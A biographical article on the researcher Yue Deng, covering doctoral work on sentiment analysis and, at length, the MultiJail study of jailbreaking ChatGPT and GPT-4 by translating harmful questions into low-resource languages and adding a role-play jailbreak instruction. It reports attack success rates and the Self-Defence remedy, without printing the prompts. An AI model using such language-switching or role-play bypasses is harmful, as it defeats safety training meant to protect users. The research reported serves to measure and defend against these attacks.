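# Yue Deng: Research Career and Work on the Safety of Multilingual Language Models

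## Education, employers and collaborators

Yue Deng is a computer scientist in Singapore who works on large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. They took a first degree and a doctorate at Nanyang Technological University (NTU), did part of the doctoral research at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, and then moved to MiroMind, a research company based in Singapore. Deng's best-known work is a paper from the doctorate, *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). It tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 with the same harmful questions in English and nine other languages. Both models gave unsafe answers roughly three times as often in languages with very little text on the web as in languages with plenty of it. The paper appeared at ICLR 2024, one of the main machine-learning conferences, when most work on the safety of these models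 dealt with English.

A few terms come up throughout Deng's work. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to continue or answer text. In pre-training, the stage that uses by far the most text, the network learns to predict what comes next in pages collected largely from the web, and it picks up some ability in whatever languages those pages contain. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Safety training is fine-tuning meant to make the model refuse or defuse harmful requests. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers and the training pushes the model towards the kind they preferred.

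A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its safety training should have prevented. Jailbreaks often use trickery, such as telling the model to play a character who has no rules. Deng and colleagues argued that translating a harmful request could be enough. A model learns languages in pre-training and learns to refuse requests later, mostly from English examples, so it may refuse a question in English but answer it in Swahili.

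### From NTU to MiroMind

Most of the dates in Deng's career come from the research group of Sinno Jialin Pan, Deng's doctoral supervisor, who now works at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK). In October 2024, CUHK's *Group Members* page still listed Deng as a doctoral student at NTU, with a bachelor's degree in computer science from the same university. Deng was a research assistant in Pan's group from August 2019 to July 2020 and started the doctorate the following month under what the page calls the "Alibaba-NTU Talent Programme".

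Deng's doctoral thesis is *Advancing Sentiment Understanding and Safety in NLP Systems* (Deng, 2025). NLP, or natural language processing, is the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Deng and Pan signed the thesis declarations on 10 March 2025, and NTU awarded the doctorate that year. A later version of CUHK's *Group Members* lists Deng among the graduates, as a research scientist at MiroMind in Singapore, and the entry was unchanged in late November 2026. The exact month of the move is uncertain, but Deng co-wrote a paper on MiroMind's first reasoning model that appeared in July 2025, which suggests a move in the spring or early summer.

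Yue Deng is a common name, and at least two other researchers share it. One is a professor at Beihang University in Beijing. Another is a doctoral candidate in human-computer interaction at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology who has worked with a security and privacy group at a Max Planck institute, so a search for "Yue Deng" and "AI safety" can turn up the wrong person. CSAuthors, a computer science bibliography site, has a separate entry for the NTU researcher, *Yue Deng*, with eleven papers from 2023 to 2025. Deng's own profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, is also titled *Yue Deng* and lists the jailbreak study and the 2025 papers on reasoning models under one account.

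### A doctorate inside a company

Deng's doctorate was of a kind that Singapore's government promotes through the Industrial Postgraduate Programme (IPP) of the Economic Development Board (EDB), the state agency that works to attract investment and industry. Under the programme, a company employs a student who is also enrolled full-time at a university. The company and a professor agree on a research project, and each side provides a supervisor. According to NTU's *Industrial Postgraduate Programme (IPP)*, the programme aims to train people for research and development jobs in industry.

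Alibaba's version began on 3 September 2018, when NTU (2018) announced the Alibaba Talent Programme. EDB's *Alibaba launches post graduate talent programme in Singapore* reported that the first intake, due in January 2019, would have 20 to 30 students. Deng started nineteen months after that planned intake.

The terms NTU has published come from later intakes, so they are only a guide to Deng's arrangement. NTU's *Alibaba Talent Programme 2023* offered a salary of S$5,000 a month for four years, full tuition fees and the employer's contributions to Singapore's compulsory savings scheme. Some of this is public money, because EDB and the company sponsor each student jointly. The current national terms include a fixed allowance of S$4,000 a month, capped for a doctoral student at S$192,000, or four years' worth. Deng's doctorate took about four years and seven months from enrolment to the signing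 of the thesis, which is longer than the four years in Alibaba's later offer but within the five-year limit that NTU now gives for the national scheme.

Students divide their time between the university and the company. For the 2023 intake, the programme asked them to spend at least half their time at Alibaba's premises. A year later, NTU's *Alibaba Talent Programme* asked applicants to be ready for "up to 50%". About half is a reasonable guess for Deng. "Alibaba's premises" could also mean a building on the NTU campus, where the company and the university run a joint research institute. The launch plans also included stays at Alibaba's campuses in Hangzhou and Beijing.

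It is also unclear whether Deng was a full-time Alibaba employee from the start. In 2018 EDB described a full-time job at Alibaba as something top students might get at the end of the programme, but according to later NTU pages, every student is a full-time employee from the start. Deng's intake fell between the two descriptions. By 2023 Deng was using an Alibaba e-mail address and listing Alibaba's research arm, DAMO Academy, ahead of NTU as an affiliation. In the thesis, Deng thanks a list of "colleagues at Alibaba Group".

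Three of the jailbreak study's four authors, Deng included, gave DAMO Academy as an affiliation, and both models in the main tests belonged to OpenAI, a competitor of the company. That is a reason to look closely at the methods, but not much of a reason to distrust the result, because the affiliations are on the first page and the authors released their test questions, so anyone with access to the models could run them again. IPP contracts also cover publication, and the university and the company negotiate who owns any intellectual property. Whatever Deng's contract contained, it did not prevent the publication of the study or its data.

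Deng's doctoral programme goes by several names. It is the "Joint PhD Program between DAMO Academy and Nanyang Technological University" in a footnote to the jailbreak paper and the Alibaba-NTU Talent Programme on CUHK's page, and in the thesis Deng thanks their "IPP mates". Xingxuan Li, one of those mates, describes his own doctorate as a joint programme of NTU and DAMO Academy and lists the Alibaba Talent Programme for 2021 to 2025 on the same page, so the names all refer to one programme. Supervision and funding were joint, but NTU alone awarded the degree.

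In the thesis, Deng thanks Lidong Bing of Alibaba's DAMO Academy for the chance to join his team "for two meaningful years", which suggests that Deng was on the team for only part of the doctorate. Deng doesn't date the two years, but they almost certainly include 2023, because Deng's papers begin that year and Bing co-authored all of that year's papers.

### Pan, Bing and Zhang

Three senior researchers worked with Deng on the jailbreak study and on most of the sentiment papers before it. Pan was Deng's academic supervisor. His field is transfer learning, which means adapting a model trained on one kind of data to work on another. The IEEE, the main professional body for electrical engineers, elected him a Fellow for his contributions to the field, according to CUHK's *Prof. Sinno Jialin PAN Elected as IEEE Fellow 2025*. Pan trained as an applied mathematician, received his doctorate in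 Hong Kong in 2011 and headed a text analytics laboratory at a Singapore government institute before he joined NTU in 2014.

Pan moved to CUHK in December 2022, a little over two years into Deng's doctorate. He writes in *Sinno Jialin Pan (Ph.D.)* that he kept his NTU professorship, on leave, until March 2025, which explains how he could supervise the rest of the doctorate. He signed the declaration in Deng's thesis that same month. He is still a professor at CUHK, where he directs a laboratory for machine learning and symbolic reasoning, and since August 2025 he has also been vice-chairman of his department, responsible for postgraduates.

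Bing led the team at Alibaba. In *Curriculum Vitae*, he describes himself as research and development director at DAMO Academy and head of its multilingual team, a post he took in 2018 after working at the Chinese internet company Tencent. He specialised in languages with little training text. He was probably Deng's official co-supervisor at the company, as he was for Li, though Deng uses the word "supervisor" only for Pan.

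Bing has since left Alibaba for Shanda Group, an investment firm whose founder, Tianqiao Chen, is funding AI research. Shanda's *Lidong Bing* introduces him as chief AI scientist of the group's new research institute, while Bing uses the title of vice president and chief scientist of the group. MiroMind's *Realignment of Operational Focus and International Compliance Standards* (2026), a joint statement with Shanda, describes MiroMind as a Shanda subsidiary devoted to research on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. Deng's employer, MiroMind, therefore belongs to the group where Bing, their former team leader, is chief scientist. In January 2025, two months before Deng signed the thesis, Bing was advertising research posts at Shanda's institute, with Singapore among the locations. Li also went to MiroMind. It looks very much as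 if part of the old DAMO circle moved together, although none of this proves that Bing hired Deng.

Wenxuan Zhang was the closest of the three to Deng's daily work. He joined Alibaba in Singapore after a doctorate at CUHK, and an earlier version of his home page lists his fields as language processing and trustworthy AI. Deng thanks him in the thesis for "mentorship and friendship". Bing's list of papers includes five with Deng as an author. Zhang is a co-author of all five, and Pan of four. Zhang was also the corresponding author of the jailbreak study. In February 2025 he became an assistant professor at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, and a year later he won a fellowship from Singapore's National Research Foundation. He now runs a laboratory whose subjects include language models for many languages and cultures, AI agents in social settings, and ways of making small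 models more efficient.

The earlier work of Zhang, Bing and Pan helps explain Deng's choice of topics. Zhang and Bing had been publishing since 2021 on aspect-based sentiment analysis (identifying which feature of a thing a text judges, in which words, and whether favourably) and on doing it with models that generate their answers as text. Pan was interested in transferring what a model has learned from one domain to another, and one of his earlier students had written a thesis on mining opinions across domains and languages. Deng's first paper, in 2023, combined these two lines of research. Moving on to harmful questions in Bengali and Javanese was a bigger change, but a team that specialised in languages with little training text was a natural place for that work.

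### The authorship statement

The jailbreak study has four authors and other papers by Deng have a dozen, so readers normally have to guess what each person did. By custom, the first author of a machine learning paper is usually the person who did most of the work, and the last is a senior researcher, but the order doesn't identify a main contributor when two people share first place. In two of the four papers in Deng's thesis, Deng and one other author have asterisks beside their names, which usually means that they contributed equally but doesn't show who did which part, such as writing the code.

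For these four papers, Deng's thesis gives a better record of who did what. In the Authorship Attribution Statement, before the acknowledgements, Deng lists every chapter based on joint work and sets out each co-author's contribution, including who had the idea, who ran which experiments and who drafted which parts of the text. Deng signed and dated the statement. In the declaration on the facing page, Pan confirmed that, to the best of his knowledge, the research and writing were Deng's own except where the statement credits others.

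This statement is stronger evidence than a CV or a home page. A candidate who overstated their part would be misleading examiners in front of a supervisor who co-authored all four papers and knew how the work had gone. In places, Deng also credits someone else with the original idea or a large share of the writing, which a person trying to inflate their own role would be unlikely to do.

The credits in the thesis are still Deng's own account. The other co-authors did not countersign them, and Pan vouched for the thesis as a whole, not for each line of the credits. The credits also cover only four of the eleven papers in the CSAuthors list. For the other seven, including those on the regional language models and everything from MiroMind, the main guide to what Deng did is the order of the names and any notes the authors added.

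## Research on sentiment analysis

Sentiment analysis uses computers to identify opinions and feelings in written text, such as product reviews or social media posts. The simplest kind labels a whole review positive or negative. A single label doesn't fit a review that praises a restaurant's food but criticizes its service, so aspect-based sentiment analysis identifies each thing the writer judges and the sentiment toward it. In the thesis, Deng gives the example "The apple is sweet," where the aspect is "apple", the opinion word is "sweet" and the sentiment is positive.

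Deng worked on three papers on sentiment analysis, all first released in 2023, one of which appeared at a conference in 2024. Newer models have since replaced all those tested in the papers, so the scores reflect performance at the time.

### From laptop reviews to restaurant reviews

A model trained on laptop reviews does worse on restaurant reviews, because people judge different things and use different words. "Hot" is usually praise for soup and a complaint about a laptop. Labeling some restaurant reviews by hand would help, but marking every aspect and opinion word is slow and expensive. In *Bidirectional Generative Framework for Cross-domain Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proposed BGCA, a method meant to work without those labels. They presented it at ACL, the main conference on computational linguistics. Most earlier methods needed a separate design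 for each task, and some needed extra resources, such as lists of opinion words for the new domain.

BGCA uses T5, a small language model that takes text in and puts text out. Going from laptops to restaurants, it works like this:

1. The researchers train the model on labelled laptop reviews. It takes a sentence and writes out the labels as text, with markers to show which words are aspects, which are opinions and what the sentiment is.
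2. They run the model on unlabelled restaurant reviews. It can output only the markers and words from the sentence itself, which keeps the labels relevant to restaurants, but some of them are wrong.
3. They train the same model in reverse on the laptop reviews, so that it writes a sentence to fit a set of labels. Then they feed it the imperfect restaurant labels, and it writes a new sentence for each set.
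4. They discard the bad pairs and train the model in the original direction again, on the laptop reviews and the generated sentences together.

In the third step, the model writes a new sentence from the label alone, which can produce a correct training pair even when the label was wrong for the original sentence. For example, the model labelled the real review "Our waitress wasn't mean, but not especially warm or attentive either" as negative, while human annotators had marked it as neutral. Training on that pair would have taught the model a mistake. From the label alone, the model wrote "The waitress didn't even answer my question", which is negative.

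The generated sentences can be strange because the aspects come from restaurants and much of the rest comes from laptop reviews. One praised the service "from Toshiba". To remove bad sentence-label pairs, the researchers dropped any sentence that lacked the words in its label. They also ran the model on each new sentence and kept the pair only if the model produced the same label again.

They tested BGCA on reviews of laptops, restaurants, digital devices and web services, in four tasks that differ in how much of the full answer the model must give. They measured F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers that it finds. An answer counted as correct only if every part matched the human label exactly.

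| Task | Answer for "The apple is sweet" | BGCA (F1) | Best earlier method (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspect term extraction | apple | 52.15 | 50.00 |
| Unified aspect-based sentiment analysis | apple, positive | 46.07 | 43.46 |
| Aspect-opinion pair extraction | apple, sweet | 62.37 | 59.09 |
| Aspect sentiment triplet extraction | apple, sweet, positive | 55.80 | 53.73 |

These are gains of two to three points. The top two rows compare BGCA with a strong model that had also trained on about 3.8 million shopping reviews. The baselines in the bottom two rows were weaker. Nobody had published cross-domain results on those tasks, so Deng and colleagues had to compare BGCA with methods designed for a single domain. The best of these was GAS, an earlier text-generating method that Zhang had helped to develop.

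The averages also don't show that older methods beat BGCA whenever the new domain was digital devices. In the transfer from restaurants to devices, the generated sentences lowered the F1 for finding aspects from 42.49 after the first training step alone to 37.15 after the whole procedure. From laptops to restaurants, it rose from 55.39 to 69.53.

The researchers also ran an ablation, removing or replacing parts of the method to see what each contributed. Training on the real reviews with the model's own imperfect labels, instead of on the generated sentences, lowered the average over the four tasks from 54.10 to 51.25. Almost all of that loss was in finding aspects and matching them with sentiments. On triplets, the simpler procedure scored slightly higher, at 55.99. Using separate models for the two directions lowered the score by only about half a point.

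Most of the improvement came from sentences in which the first model had wrongly found no aspects. Among sentences with several aspects, the share with every aspect identified correctly rose from 26.61% to 37.20%. Among sentences with no aspect, the share labeled correctly fell from 45.31% to 36.48%, because the final model more often predicted aspects that weren't there.

The main limitation given in the paper is that BGCA needs three rounds of training, which takes more time and computing power and could make the method hard to use on large collections of text. In the thesis, Deng suggests that LLMs could both label and write the sentences better than T5, and leaves that for future research. Deng also takes credit in the thesis for the idea, code, experiments and first draft.

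### ChatGPT against small trained models

When the BGCA paper came out in May 2023, ChatGPT could already label a review without any special training, which raised the question of whether small models trained for one task were still needed. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2024) examined this question on 13 tasks and 26 datasets in *Sentiment Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, first released the same month as the BGCA paper.

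The researchers compared a 770-million-parameter version of T5 with four LLMs, two from OpenAI (ChatGPT and text-davinci-003) and two open models (Flan-T5 and Flan-UL2). The LLMs got only an instruction, while T5 trained on the full training data for each dataset. To keep the datasets balanced, the researchers used at most 500 test examples from each.

| Type of task | ChatGPT, no examples | T5, fully trained |
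|---|---|---|
| Sentiment classification | 78.24 | 80.65 |
| Aspect-based sentiment analysis | 34.47 | 61.06 |
| Other tasks, such as detecting irony, hate speech or emotion | 62.61 | 73.05 |

These averages come from Deng's thesis, which corrects an error in one restaurant score. Because of that error, the 2023 preprint reported 37.09 for ChatGPT on aspect-based analysis. The averages combine different measures, mostly accuracy and F1, so they are best compared within each row.

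The LLMs did about as well as T5 at judging whether text was positive or negative. ChatGPT classified 94.20% of film reviews correctly and T5 93.93%. Both scored lower on business reviews with five possible ratings, where ChatGPT got 52.40% and T5 65.60%. ChatGPT also did badly when the writer only implied a feeling. It scored 54.98%, slightly less than it would have got by always giving the most common answer.

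The gap was widest when the answer needed a fixed structure. The hardest task was to extract quadruples, each consisting of an aspect, its category (such as food quality), an opinion and a sentiment. On two sets of restaurant reviews, ChatGPT had F1 scores of 10.46 and 14.02, compared with 41.08 and 50.58 for T5. Flan-T5 and Flan-UL2 scored zero on every aspect-based dataset because they could hardly produce the required format, so these scores partly measure how well a model follows instructions.

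Training wasn't always an advantage. In detecting hate speech against immigrants and women, T5 trained on the task scored 46.94, below random guessing, while Flan-UL2 scored 70.80 without training on it.

The LLMs also did much better than the small models when labelled examples were scarce. With one example for each kind of sentiment, ChatGPT scored 44.45 on triplets and T5 scored 6.81. T5 needed roughly five to ten times as many examples to match ChatGPT's results with ten of each kind. The practical advice in 2023 was that an LLM was good enough for basic classification or for tasks with little labelled data, but that training a small model was better for structured answers when there were plenty of labels.

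Zhang and colleagues also tried five different wordings of the instruction for each task. Classification scores barely changed, with a few exceptions, but aspect-based scores varied a lot. Even the single word "analyze" sometimes led to a long explanation when the instruction had asked only for a label. Two studies could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model because they worded their instructions differently.

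That was one reason they built a benchmark, SentiEval. They also thought that most evaluations covered too few tasks, and that a bare sentence with a label looked nothing like how people use an LLM. SentiEval combines all 26 datasets into 12,224 test items. Each task has ten instructions, five written by GPT-4 and five by the researchers, and every item gets one of them at random. About half the items also include worked examples. Every model gets the same fixed mixture, so none gains from a lucky choice of wording.

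On SentiEval, ChatGPT came first with 47.55% and Flan-UL2 second with 38.82%, although the two had been within a point of each other on classification under the original instructions. The researchers attribute the wider gap to ChatGPT's better handling of varied instructions. This means that SentiEval measures instruction following as well as sentiment analysis. A model can judge a review correctly and still get no credit if it adds a sentence of explanation.

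Zhang and Deng were joint first authors, and the thesis describes how they divided the work. Deng collected the datasets, ran the zero-shot and few-shot tests, and wrote the experiments and analysis sections. Zhang ran the experiments on wording and on SentiEval and wrote the introduction and the survey of earlier work. The comparison between LLMs and small models is therefore mainly Deng's work, and the benchmark is mainly Zhang's. Bing Liu (a different person from Lidong Bing), who wrote a well-known textbook on sentiment analysis, suggested the third group of tasks.

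Later studies suggest that the gap on structured tasks has narrowed but not closed. Hellwig and Kruschwitz (2025), in *Do we still need Human Annotators?*, gave LLMs 40 examples of the quadruple task and reached 52.46 on the restaurant reviews where ChatGPT had scored 14.02 with no examples. The best trained method scored 60.39. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DimABSA*, also found that trained models did better, though the best of these are now often LLMs themselves. On a related set of tasks in six languages, GPT-5 mini and Kimi K2 Thinking did reasonably well from instructions and a few examples, but fine-tuned open models with 70 and 120 billion parameters did better.

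Some of the gap may also come from scoring by exact matching, which counts "delicious food" as wrong if the annotator marked only "delicious". In *Dependency Reasoning for Aspect Sentiment Quadruple Prediction*, Esfandyari, Soleymanbaigi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an LLM that scored 64.10 on the same restaurant reviews by exact matching. When they used OpenAI's o3 model to judge whether each answer meant the same as the human label, the score rose to 77.20. With GPT-4o as the judge, it was 71.58. Still, exact matching probably hurt ChatGPT more than T5 in 2023, because T5 had been trained on many examples of where the annotators began and ended a phrase.

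### SOUL

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argued in *SOUL* (Sentiment and Opinion Understanding of Language) that sentiment analysis was not solved, though high scores on film reviews had led many people to think it more or less was. A model can often tell that a review is positive by spotting a few cheerful words, without working out what the writer liked or why. They designed a harder test, modelled on reading comprehension exams, and presented it at the EMNLP conference that year. Deng was first author but did not make the paper a chapter of the thesis.

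In SOUL's main task, a model gets a review and a statement about it, and has to decide whether the statement is true, false or "not given", meaning that the review doesn't give enough information to tell. In one example, a reviewer of the film *Raptor Planet* mocks its "award-winning editors" for reusing the same shot and adds "Wow, what genius". A model that only looks for words of praise will mistake this sarcasm for praise. In a companion task, the model also has to explain its answer.

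The dataset has 15,028 statements about 3,638 reviews of businesses, films and television shows. Annotators wrote the statements and were told to avoid easy ones, such as a statement that a customer disliked a product. A separate group then labelled the statements without seeing the original answers, and an expert settled any disagreements. The researchers left out reviews that had only simple statements.

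People got 99.15% of the answers right. The best model, a version of Flan-T5 with no training on the dataset, got 81.72%. Three small models trained on the dataset scored between 75% and 80%, and ChatGPT scored lowest at 72.09%. ChatGPT mainly had difficulty with "not given" items, which it tended to label "false". These errors may reflect difficulty with the three categories as much as difficulty with sentiment, since ChatGPT had no examples showing the difference between "false" and "not given". The human score is also a demanding comparison, because the checking process had already removed much of the doubt about the right answers.

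ChatGPT improved by about six points, to 78.04%, when it had to justify its answers. None of the other models gained much, and some got worse. Deng and colleagues then had human judges and GPT-4 rate the explanations for 50 examples. The other models often just copied parts of the review, while ChatGPT gave proper reasons, though not always brief ones. Standard measures of word overlap with the human explanations had favoured a small version of Flan-T5, so they were a poor guide to the quality of the reasoning. GPT-4's ratings agreed closely with the human ones, and the researchers recommended it as a better automatic judge.

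## The study of unsafe answers in ten languages

In October 2023, five months after the first two sentiment papers, Deng, Zhang, Pan and Bing released the jailbreak study. According to the thesis, Deng had the idea of jailbreaking models by changing the language, wrote the code, designed and ran the experiments, and drafted the paper. The other three discussed the work with Deng regularly, made suggestions and revised the text.

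The study separates two risks. In the unintentional scenario, someone asks a harmful question in their own language, without trying to trick the model, and gets a dangerous answer that the model would not have given in English. In the paper's example, ChatGPT refused to answer a question about self-harm in English and Chinese but answered it in Thai and Swahili. In the intentional scenario, an attacker combines a harmful question in another language with an instruction written to defeat safety training.

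### From 15 prompts to 3,150

In a pilot study, Deng and colleagues used Google Translate to turn 15 harmful English prompts from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 into 30 languages, then gave all 450 translations to ChatGPT. They grouped the languages by their share of CommonCrawl, a public collection of web pages that supplies much of the training text for LLMs. A high-resource language makes up more than 1% of CommonCrawl, a medium-resource language between 0.1% and 1%, and a low-resource language less than 0.1%. The average unsafe rate, meaning the share of answers that were harmful or complied with a harmful request, rose from about 11% in the high-resource group to about 55% in the low-resource group.

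With only 15 prompts, a single answer changes a language's rate by nearly seven percentage points. The prompts were also unusually hard because they were written to get past safety measures. The pilot was good evidence of a trend, but it couldn't be used to estimate reliably how often the trend would affect ordinary users.

For the main test, the researchers added 300 prompts from a dataset that Anthropic had built by having people try to provoke harmful answers from a model. They selected harmful conversations and kept the first sentence of each. The full set of 315 prompts covers 18 kinds of harm, most commonly violence and incitement. Native speakers translated the prompts into nine languages, three from each group, and other native speakers checked a random sample, with a target pass rate of over 97%. The resulting dataset, MultiJail, contains 3,150 prompts in ten languages.

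Few people could have graded answers in all ten languages, so the researchers translated the answers into English with Google Translate and had GPT-4 label each one safe, unsafe or invalid. Refusals counted as safe, and irrelevant or garbled answers as invalid. In the pilot, human graders had labelled the same translated answers, and Deng reports in the thesis that their agreement with GPT-4 had a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, which is high on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This doesn't rule out translation errors, because the people and GPT-4 read the same translations. GPT-4 also graded its own answers in the main test, which could have made it look safer relative to ChatGPT but would not easily explain differences between languages.

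### Harmful questions without any trickery

The first two columns of results below show the number of unsafe answers to the 315 prompts in each language. The last two show the unsafe rate when the researchers added a malicious instruction.

| Language | Resource level | ChatGPT, question only | GPT-4, question only | ChatGPT, with instruction | GPT-4, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (reference) | 2 (0.63%) | 3 (0.95%) | 72.06% | 28.25% |
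| Chinese | High | 7 (2.22%) | 11 (3.49%) | 81.27% | 41.90% |
| Italian | High | 9 (2.86%) | 8 (2.54%) | 83.17% | 44.44% |
| Vietnamese | High | 25 (7.94%) | 15 (4.76%) | 81.27% | 34.29% |
| Arabic | Medium | 19 (6.03%) | 11 (3.49%) | 82.54% | 29.84% |
| Korean | Medium | 31 (9.84%) | 12 (3.81%) | 80.00% | 34.92% |
| Thai | Medium | 57 (18.10%) | 16 (5.08%) | 81.90% | 46.67% |
| Bengali | Low | 89 (28.25%) | 40 (12.70%) | 83.17% | 38.41% |
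| Swahili | Low | 25 (7.94%) | 20 (6.35%) | 83.49% | 43.49% |
| Javanese | Low | 27 (8.57%) | 36 (11.43%) | 71.43% | 52.38% |
| Average without English | | 10.19% | 5.96% | 80.92% | 40.71% |

Both models almost always gave safe answers in English. In the other nine languages, ChatGPT gave an average of about 32 unsafe answers per language and GPT-4 about 19. ChatGPT's rate of unsafe answers rose from 4.34% in high-resource languages to 14.92% in low-resource ones, and GPT-4's rose from 3.60% to 10.16%. This roughly threefold gap is the study's best-known finding.

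For ChatGPT, that finding depends heavily on Bengali. Without it, the low-resource average would be 8.25%, about twice the high-resource rate but below the medium-resource rate of 11.32%. ChatGPT gave more unsafe answers in Thai than in Swahili and Javanese combined, and exactly as many in Swahili as in Vietnamese. GPT-4's results fit the pattern better, because each of the three low-resource languages had a higher rate than any medium- or high-resource language. The amount of web text in a language is therefore only a rough guide to the risk. It is also a poor guide to how many people face that risk, since Bengali has 285 million native speakers by the paper's figure.

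A low unsafe rate can also mean that a model can't write the language properly. In Javanese, about 11% of ChatGPT's answers and 13% of GPT-4's were invalid. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, had an average unsafe rate of only 2.82%, but a third of its answers in the low-resource languages were invalid. SeaLLM-v2, a model built for South-East Asian languages, did better than both OpenAI models in Thai, Vietnamese and Javanese.

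The researchers found the same main result when they changed the set-up. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to an average of 11.15% of machine-translated prompts, slightly more than with human translations, so an attacker would not need to know the language. When the researchers let ChatGPT vary its wording at random, instead of always choosing the most likely next word, the average over three runs was 11.44% and the three language groups ranked in the same order.

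### Adding a malicious instruction

For the intentional scenario, the researchers took a popular role-play instruction from a website where people shared jailbreaks and attached it, in English, to each translated question. The most alarming figures in the paper's abstract are the resulting average unsafe rates outside English, 80.92% for ChatGPT and 40.71% for GPT-4. With English questions, the same instruction produced unsafe rates of 72.06% for ChatGPT and 28.25% for GPT-4, so changing the language added 8.86 and 12.46 percentage points. The instruction accounted for most of the unsafe answers, especially from ChatGPT, whose unsafe rate in English was 0.63% without it.

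The difference between language groups also largely disappeared. ChatGPT's rate of unsafe answers was 81.90% in the high-resource languages and 79.37% in the low-resource ones. Deng and colleagues suggest that the instruction influenced the model so strongly that the language of the question hardly mattered. When they translated the instruction as well, ChatGPT's average fell to 58.66%, with the largest drop in the low-resource languages. They think the model understood the long instruction less well in those languages and so failed to follow it.

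The paper also gives rates for an attacker who tries each question in all nine languages and needs only one unsafe answer. Without the malicious instruction, ChatGPT gave an unsafe answer in at least one language to 44.76% of the questions, and GPT-4 did so for 27.30%. With the instruction, the rates were 99.37% and 79.05%. These rates are bound to be higher than the averages because the attacker gets nine chances with each question. If ChatGPT's failures in different languages had been unrelated, its rates in the table would have produced at least one unsafe answer for about 63% of the questions. The actual rate of 44.76% was lower because the same questions tended to get unsafe answers in several languages. The rate over nine attempts is the relevant one for an attacker with a translation tool, but it greatly overstates the risk for someone who asks a question once in their own language.

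### Self-Defence

The researchers' remedy, Self-Defence, uses the model to produce its own safety training data in other languages. They start with a few English examples. Some pair a harmful request with a refusal and an explanation, and others pair an ordinary request with a helpful answer so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. The model writes more examples of both kinds and translates them into the other languages. The researchers then fine-tune it on all of these examples.

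The researchers expanded 50 English pairs, 30% of them about harmful requests, into 500 pairs across the ten languages of MultiJail, then fine-tuned ChatGPT on them in three passes. For plain questions, its average unsafe rate outside English fell from 10.19% to 3.95%, or from 289 unsafe answers to about 112 out of 2,835. With the malicious instruction, the rate fell from 80.92% to 60.00%. The reductions are large for so little data, but an attacker using the malicious instruction would still have succeeded more often than not.

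The researchers also varied the share of safety examples to see whether a safer model would be less useful. They measured safety on 30 MultiJail prompts per language, and usefulness as the average accuracy on two multilingual tests, XNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) and X-CSQA (common-sense questions).

| Share of safety examples | Safe answers, question only | Safe answers, with instruction | Usefulness |
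|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.33% | 37.00% | 46.67% |
| 30% | 93.00% | 34.00% | 41.39% |
| 70% | 95.33% | 69.00% | 40.83% |
| 100% | 97.67% | 83.67% | 35.28% |

Usefulness fell by about 11 points between the first row and the last. Most of the loss was on XNLI, where accuracy dropped from 40.00% to 23.33%, which is worse than guessing at random among the three possible answers. Deng and colleagues suspect the safety examples were too simple, since most contained only a refusal and a short reason. They suggest fuller explanations might make the model safer with less loss of usefulness.

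The first row also raises a doubt about the result with the malicious instruction. A model fine-tuned only on ordinary examples answered 37% of those prompts safely, compared with about 18% of the full set for the original ChatGPT. Raising the share of safety examples to 30%, as in the main experiment, brought no further improvement. The samples are small, but much of the fall in the unsafe rate from 80.92% to 60.00% may have come from fine-tuning of any kind, although the safety examples clearly helped with plain questions.

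The researchers fine-tuned only one model and tested it in the same languages they had trained it on, so the experiment doesn't show whether the protection would carry over to other languages, such as Tamil or Zulu. Self-Defence also depends on the model's own translations, which are likely to be worst in the languages where protection is most needed.

### A second study in the same month

Researchers at Brown University reached a similar conclusion that October. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated 520 harmful instructions into 12 languages with Google Translate and graded the answers by hand. Fewer than 1% of the instructions got past GPT-4's safety training in English, compared with 53% in Zulu and 43% in Scots Gaelic. Across four low-resource languages, 79% of the instructions got past it in at least one.

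Deng's paper also reports a 79% rate for GPT-4, but that figure combines nine languages and includes a malicious instruction. The figure most comparable to Brown's is GPT-4's 22.86% rate of unsafe answers to plain questions in any of Deng's three low-resource languages. The gap is probably due partly to the choice of languages, since Zulu and Scots Gaelic have far less text on the web than Bengali, and partly to different prompts and grading. Bengali, the only language near the bottom of both studies' safety rankings, had almost the same rate in each, 13.27% at Brown and 12.70% in Deng's study, on the same version of GPT-4.

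The studies complement each other. Yong and colleagues at Brown covered rarer languages and used human graders, while Deng and colleagues used human translators, tested two models, distinguished ordinary users from attackers and tried a remedy. Yong's team also told OpenAI about the weakness before publishing. The ethics statement in Deng's paper mentions no such warning.

### The gap in newer models

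A rerun of Deng's test provides the best evidence on whether the gap between languages has closed. Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) gave the MultiJail prompts to 13 newer models in *ROK-FORTRESS*, a project of the company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute. The average unsafe rate was 24.5% in the low-resource languages and 22.2% in the high-resource ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The gap can be compared with the one found in 2023, but the overall unsafe rate can't, because the mix of models is so different.

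The models behind this average differed widely. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 were about equally safe in both groups of languages. The unsafe rate was higher in the low-resource languages by 2.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 8.8 points for Mistral Large 3 and 17.4 points for Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes another test of the same Llama model, in which researchers gave it 75 harmful prompts in each of six languages and had a second model grade the answers. None of the English answers were unsafe, compared with 35 of the 375 answers (9.3%) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog.

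By early 2026, several of the leading models no longer had the weakness that Deng measured, at least in the ten languages Deng tested, but some others still did. However, MultiJail has been public since 2023, and developers may have trained their models on it or on similar prompts.

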